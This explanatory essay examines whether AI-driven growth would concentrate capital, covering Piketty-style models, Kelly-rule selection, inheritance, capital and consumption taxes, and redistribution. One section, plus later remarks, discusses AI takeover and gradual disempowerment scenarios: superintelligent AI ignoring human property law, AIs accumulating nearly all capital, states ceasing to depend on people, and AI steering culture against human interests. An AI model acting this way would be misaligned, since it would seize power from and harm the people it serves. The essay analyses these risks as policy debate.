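Rich investors earn more partly because some investments have fixed costs. Outsiders can easily value a company that owns trucks and warehouses, but they have to investigate a company whose value lies in secret technology, which is only worthwhile for someone with a lot to invest. Such companies increasingly stay private. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, and Trammell and Patel expect technology to raise that share further, other things being equal. Extreme inequality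 would add to the trend, since a company has little reason to go public if small investors have hardly any money.

Young companies also create new fortunes today. Small firms often grow quickly by taking customers from large ones, and much of the gain goes to founders and early employees who were not rich before. If machines do the work of entrepreneurs, the gains go instead to whoever financed the company.

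AI could also make it cheaper to value companies and to pool small savings. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel left open which of these forces would be stronger. When Patel interviewed him in June 2026, Trammell guessed that broad investing would keep getting easier, as it has over the long run, despite the recent move toward private ownership. He noted that private companies make up well under 20% of the total value of American companies, excluding the smallest, and that OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely to go public before long. In November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public.

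Patel was more worried. Before index funds existed, he argued, even the Rockefellers could not easily have made their wealth grow as fast as the whole economy, because most of the later value came from a few companies they might have missed. He suggested index funds may have solved this problem only for a few decades. In the same conversation, Alex Imas thought the outcome depends on whether AI turns out like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, or like social media, whose owners kept much of the profit. If AI is like electricity, a fund that holds every large company would capture most of the gains.

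Easier access to investments would narrow the gap in returns, but people who save more would still pull ahead, and those who start with nothing to invest would benefit little.

### Inheritance and poor countries

Wages now help each generation build wealth. Young people save part of their pay for retirement, and their savings meanwhile supply the capital that raises the next generation's wages. If capital replaces labor, this would no longer happen, and a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. Education and talent would matter little. If parents live very long and give nothing away before they die, their children could be far poorer for most of their lives than in their last few decades, after they inherit.

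A family that spent its fortune could also never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect people to look for ways to limit their heirs' spending. People can already use trusts to leave money to descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and AI agents may be easier than human trustees to commit to a fixed policy. Charitable foundations could grow too. American law requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 30% could do this and still grow by 25%.

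The same problem arises between countries. Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who became much more productive with imported equipment and methods. As Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021, this advantage disappears when capital can replace workers. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

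Natural resources would help only some poor countries. Since resources earn only about 5% of world income, poor countries would get little more than that even if they owned every mine and oil field. Foreigners also own some of the resources in these countries, including about half of South Africa's.

A country that falls behind in relative terms could still become much richer than it is today. Trammell told Patel that when returns are very high, even small savings soon pay for a lot of consumption. He advised developing countries to start buying shares in the world economy now, through a sovereign wealth fund or by subsidizing their citizens' investments, and to keep investing in education in case AI advances slowly. Imas thought freely available AI models might let some of these countries skip stages of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking.

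### The Kelly rule and long-run selection

Keeping a fortune growing for centuries requires saving and taking neither too little risk nor too much. Under the Kelly rule, an investor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the highest long-run growth rate.

Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet any fraction of her wealth at even odds and wins 60% of the time. Under the Kelly rule, she bets 20% each time. If she wins 60 of 100 bets, she ends with about 7.5 times her original wealth. With the same number of wins, a cautious investor who bets 5% each time ends with 2.4 times her original wealth, and someone who bets half loses 97%. The average result of betting half is still enormous, because a few very lucky people win so much.

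If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, those who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything, given enough time. Trammell and Patel stress that this does not make the rule right for everyone, since people may reasonably want more or less risk. They conclude that wealth would end up with those who start out richest, save the most, invest in roughly this way and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They say that someone who starts far behind can hope to catch up only by taking unusually large risks, which will probably end in bankruptcy.

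The mathematical result holds in the limit of infinite time, so we can infer little from it about any particular century. Large differences in saving would have a noticeable effect on ownership much sooner.

### Whether human owners would keep their property

All of this assumes that the owners are human and that someone enforces their claims. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from the assumptions but considers several of them implausible, including that people remain the main owners and that property rights hold at any scale. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky compares a legal title to a crayon note waved at the sea, and sees no reason why such an AI would care about human property law.

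Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a slower way for people to lose their property. In his response to Trammell and Patel, he argues that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital that people cannot easily buy through a broad fund. AIs would understand these assets better than people do, so the human share of capital would probably fall to around zero.

Kulveit also doubts that human owners could rely on the state. People control states today partly because officials and soldiers are human, and because rulers have to fear revolts. He expects these sources of control to weaken at about the same time as labor's share falls. Trammell and Patel had suggested that ordinary people might keep some power through their capacity for destruction, since AI could make biological weapons easier to build. Kulveit replies that such weapons endanger people far more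 than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A state that did fear them would have a reason to keep its human population small and closely guarded.

Guive Assadi is more optimistic about property. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he proposes giving AIs property rights. AIs would then hesitate to seize human wealth, because doing so might disrupt the capital markets they also depend on. His argument would apply even if AIs did not need human workers, so people could live entirely on investment income.

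Even if Assadi is right about seizure, AIs that own capital could grow richer than human owners by saving more of their returns. At a return of 10%, an AI that reinvested everything would have about six times as much after a century as a person who started with the same fortune and reinvested 80%. Zvi makes a similar point, noting that Trammell and Patel discuss the growth of charitable trusts but leave out AIs as owners.

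Trammell and Patel explore what Piketty's model implies if AI brings about growth driven by capital, and they make no claim about when that will happen. The model assumes that people still own the capital and courts still recognize their ownership, so the result describes how people would divide whatever capital they still owned.

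## Whether to tax capital, and what the tax would cost

Trammell and Patel think governments would have to tax capital to change who ends up owning it. They adopt Piketty's best-known proposal, a global tax on capital with rates that rise steeply for larger fortunes. They argue that once machines can replace labor, essentially nothing else would keep inequality from becoming extreme.

The case for such a heavy tax depends on caring how much people have relative to one another. Keeping everyone out of poverty would be much cheaper. If an economy grew by 8% a year for 50 years, a tax of 3% of output would then raise more than the whole economy produced at the start. Zvi thinks a very small tax would let everyone live in great comfort, if someone could enforce it. In Marginal Revolution's *A final remark on AGI and taxation* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who expect artificial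 general intelligence (AGI) should call for tax cuts, since the extra output would ease the American government's debt problem. Trammell and Patel worry instead that concentrated wealth brings concentrated power, which a guaranteed income would not prevent.

### Inheritances, land and limits on saving

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidize small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn child. People seem to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and roughly half of what they leave is money they did not live to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore do less to discourage saving than a tax people pay while alive. It would raise little if rich people stopped dying, which Zvi considers likely with such advanced technology.

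Taxes on land and natural resources would neither slow growth nor drive capital abroad, because landlords cannot produce less land or move it. But such taxes cannot raise more than the resources earn. Nobody will want to own an acre that brings in $100 a year if the tax on it is $110. Resources earn about 5% of income, while American governments now collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. Urban land makes the tax base larger, since people and businesses pay to be near one another, but Trammell and Patel expect this part of the base to shrink as capital becomes more mobile. By contrast, in *Taxation in a strong AI world* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen predicts that good homes in good locations will be extremely valuable and suggests taxing them more.

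Trammell and Patel also propose ways to weaken the forces that concentrate ownership. Governments could let banks invest deposits more freely, so that small savers earn returns closer to those of large investors. They could make it cheaper for companies to go public, or tax private companies more. They could also require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. An owner who earns 10% a year on her wealth and has to spend 4% of it can increase it by at most 6% a year. Zvi objects that owners would waste enormous resources to meet the minimum and that nobody could clearly define spending. Trammell and Patel concede that some people would try to count research and development as spending.

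### What a capital tax does to growth

A tax on capital discourages saving in any economy, but it does more damage when growth comes from machines making more machines. Today, less saving leaves the economy with less capital but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, which depends on labor-saving technology. If capital is almost the only input, less saving lowers the growth rate itself. The economist Tom Holden raised this objection, quoted on Marginal Revolution. Trammell and Patel acknowledge in their essay that the tax would slow growth, but they would accept that to limit inequality.

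Suppose capital earns 10% a year after depreciation, people discount the future by 2% a year, and a 1% increase in consumption is worth the same to them however much they already consume (logarithmic utility). Consumption and the economy then both grow at the return on saving minus the discount rate, or 8% a year. A 30% tax on capital income cuts the return to savers to 7% and growth to 5%. After 50 years of continuous compounding, the economy is 12 times its original size instead of 55 times, or about 22% of what it would have been without the tax.

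In an economy more like today's, with a capital share of one third and an elasticity of substitution of one, the same tax would eventually lower output by about 16%. Growth would then return to its old rate.

The tax slows growth, but people also consume more when saving pays less. If the government pays out the revenue, total consumption is therefore higher for about the first 30 years than it would have been without the tax. After that it is lower, by a growing margin.

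### Taxing consumption instead

A flat tax on consumption avoids the loss of growth because it does not change the reward for waiting. Suppose someone can spend $100 now, or invest it at 10% and spend $110 next year. If a tax adds 50% to every price, she can buy about $67 worth of goods now or $73 worth next year, so waiting still gets her 10% more. Under the 30% tax on capital income, waiting would get her only 7% more.

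Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that in an economy without labor, a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 50% tax works like a levy of one third, and a 150% tax like a levy of 60%. If the government pays out the revenue equally, it can make people's consumption as close to equal as it likes by raising the rate. Here is the earlier example with both taxes, again with equal payments to everyone.

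| | No tax | 30% tax on capital income | 150% flat tax on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Output after 50 years, compared with the start | 55 times | 12 times | 55 times |
| Consumption of a person who owns nothing, compared with the average | none | 60% | 60% |

A person who owns nothing starts out with less under the consumption tax, because everyone else is saving more, but is better off from about the 30th year.

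On January 3, 2026, Trammell and Patel added to their essay that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally, would cause no inefficiency in an economy where output depends only on capital. In a footnote they thank Holden for pressing the point that taxing consumption could equalize income after tax. They maintain that a flat tax would not stop ownership from concentrating. People who save more would still accumulate wealth faster, and could end up with nearly all the capital even while the tax on their spending supports everyone else. To prevent this, the tax would have to take a larger fraction of larger fortunes over time. A consumption tax with rising rates could do that, but unlike the flat tax it would slow growth, because people who save now would consume more later and be taxed at a higher rate.

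Trammell and Patel note that if income were all that mattered, the state could own all the capital and pay everyone the same amount. They think the main reason to keep private property at all is to distribute power widely.

Albrecht reports a related objection from the economist Basil Halperin, that governments could still tax consumption or land after labor income had disappeared. The objection is convincing if the goal is mainly to raise revenue or make living standards more equal, though a land tax alone would raise too little. The argument that governments must tax capital is convincing only if the goal is to equalize ownership itself.

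Very high consumption taxes also have practical problems. People evade them, and rich people can postpone their spending until a government lowers the rate. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that if the consumption tax cannot go high enough, a government should add some tax on capital income. A small tax of this kind reduces inequality noticeably and barely distorts saving.

### Who pays while workers are still needed

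Albrecht's main objection is that workers would bear a capital tax in the decades before labor's share gets close to zero, which he doubts it ever will. A tax lowers the return on saving, so people save less until capital is scarce enough for its pre-tax return to make up the difference. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because owners can avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it. Albrecht adds that wages fall more when machines can easily replace workers, since firms then cut back more on capital as it becomes expensive.

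Whether a worker loses overall depends on who receives the revenue. In an economy that produces 100 with an elasticity of one, suppose workers earn 67 and owners 33. Ignoring depreciation, a 30% tax on capital income eventually lowers output to 84 and wages to 56. Workers lose 11 and the tax raises only 8, so they would be worse off as a group even if they received all of it. But if the revenue were divided equally among them, those who earn less than about 77% of the average wage would gain. Using American data, Lukas Mayr of the University of Essex similarly finds that a higher capital tax would lower wages, but that the bottom two thirds of the income distribution would gain if the government divided the extra revenue equally.

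Transfers compensate workers better as labor's share falls. Suppose the elasticity is two and workers would earn 6 out of an output of 100 without the tax. If slower growth under the tax reduces output to 22, wages fall to 2.8, but a 30% tax on capital income raises 5.8, so workers who receive the revenue have 8.6 instead of 6. If machines can replace workers perfectly, the tax does not lower wages, because a worker's output no longer depends on the amount of capital. Owners also cannot pass the tax on, because making capital scarcer does not raise its return.

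Trammell and Patel have this later stage in mind, when almost all income comes from capital and there is little else to tax. Albrecht's argument is a good reason not to adopt their proposal much earlier, at least for anyone whose main concern is average wages.

### Why capital would be harder to tax

Owners usually avoid a tax by investing new money in another country and letting their old equipment wear out, rather than by shipping machines abroad. High returns speed up this shift. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she invests all her income in the other. At a return of 5%, she will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. At a return of 100%, this takes about seven months. Faster depreciation has the same effect, and AI chips depreciate several times as fast as the 5–10%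 a year once commonly assumed for capital.

Today capital also has to go where workers have the right skills. Robot factories could operate in nearly empty countries, and perhaps eventually at sea or in space, where no government has jurisdiction.

Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate, but they expect automation to make this harder too. Tax havens are easy to pressure now because their populations and economies are small. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers. A haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. If capital earns 30% and people are as impatient as in the earlier example, an untaxed economy grows by 28% a year and one with a 30% tax on capital income grows by 19%. A haven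 that started with 1% of the world's capital would have more than all other countries combined after about 50 years, even if no capital moved there.

The authors have a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments monitor one another and commit to punishing those that break an agreement. Zvi is more confident, and thinks the most powerful countries could use capital controls and force weaker ones to comply if they wanted to.

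### From taxing wages to taxing AI

Korinek and his University of Virginia colleague Lee Lockwood start from the question of how governments would pay for themselves. Modern states depend heavily on taxing wages. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a flat wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs),

where s is labor's share and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output at a labor share of 60%, but less than 10% at a labor share of 10%.

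As wages shrink, Korinek and Lockwood would move to taxing consumption. A rate of about 37.5% would replace all current American taxes. They would tax AI services that consumers buy, but generally not the chips and robots that firms use, because taxing those would discourage investment. They would also tax profits beyond what makes an investment worthwhile, such as those from monopolies or control of radio frequencies. Taxing these profits does not reduce investment, although in practice it is hard to tell them from a reward for taking risks.

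Consumption taxes stop working if AI systems come to own most of the capital and use it for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood compare this capital to a growing tree, because the more people harvest now, the less is left to grow. In their simplest model, an AI owns all the capital and people live entirely on what they collect from it. The best tax is then about 4% of the capital each year, a common estimate of how much people discount the future. Capital that would otherwise grow by 20% a year still grows by about 15% under this tax, whereas a 20% tax would make it shrink. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best rate in the same economy is about 11%.

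The model assumes that people can collect a tax from an AI that owns everything, which Yudkowsky and Kulveit would dispute. Korinek and Lockwood see a need for a capital tax only once AIs hold the wealth, whereas Trammell and Patel want one earlier, to keep wealth from concentrating among people.

Trammell and Korinek discuss taxes only briefly, at the end of their growth survey. They write that AI may vindicate Piketty's fears about concentrated capital and that governments should consider how to respond. They refer readers to Korinek and Lockwood for details.

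### Giving everyone shares

A government could also use tax revenue to make everyone a shareholder. In the June 2026 conversation with Patel, Imas said he prefers this in some respects to a universal basic income, because shareholders have a property right, whereas people who can no longer earn a living would depend on whoever was in power to keep sending the checks. But shares would take years to pay much, so he expects countries would also need something faster, such as a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes immediately.

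Patel asked what would happen if the government handed out shares in Anthropic but the profits went to an unknown robotics company. He also worried that a wealth tax would start low and keep rising, as the income tax did, and that investors would invest less in anticipation. Trammell replied that what a government taxes and what it distributes are separate choices. It could raise money with a broad tax, for example on consumption, and use it to buy shares on the market for everyone. He thought this would probably be better than seizing part of a well-known company.

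Korinek and Lockwood see public investment funds as a form of insurance. If AI disappoints, the funds' shares earn little, but governments can still tax wages. If AI replaces workers, wage taxes bring in less just as the shares become valuable.

A single grant of shares would not keep ownership equal for long. If capital grows by 8% a year and a recipient spends all the income from her shares, her part of the total falls to about a fiftieth of its original size in 50 years. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast poorer owners can spend their capital. Otherwise, governments would have to keep redistributing.

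### Whether voters could still redistribute

Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier in an automated economy as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to limit income taxes to encourage hard work, and voters consider inherited wealth less fair than high wages. But democracy might not last. According to a well-known theory, it spread because industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize. If workers lose that power, they may lose their political influence too.

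The authors answer with a comparison to physical fitness. People once stayed fit through their work, and when work became less physical, they started going to the gym. They argue that societies could likewise find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared after labor loses its value. Their main suggestion is the capacity for destruction, which Kulveit thinks offers no protection.

Kulveit expects states to stop depending on people. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he also objects that they treat people's preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them. If AI pushed culture in a harmful direction, people might vote against their own interests, and neither their votes nor their capital would protect them. Zvi expects massive redistribution if voters keep control. If they lose it, he thinks people without capital would depend on the charity of whoever took over.

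This is a reason to spread ownership while voters still have influence, since they may be unable to pass a tax later. Spreading ownership does not fully answer Kulveit, because shareholders also need a state willing to enforce their claims.
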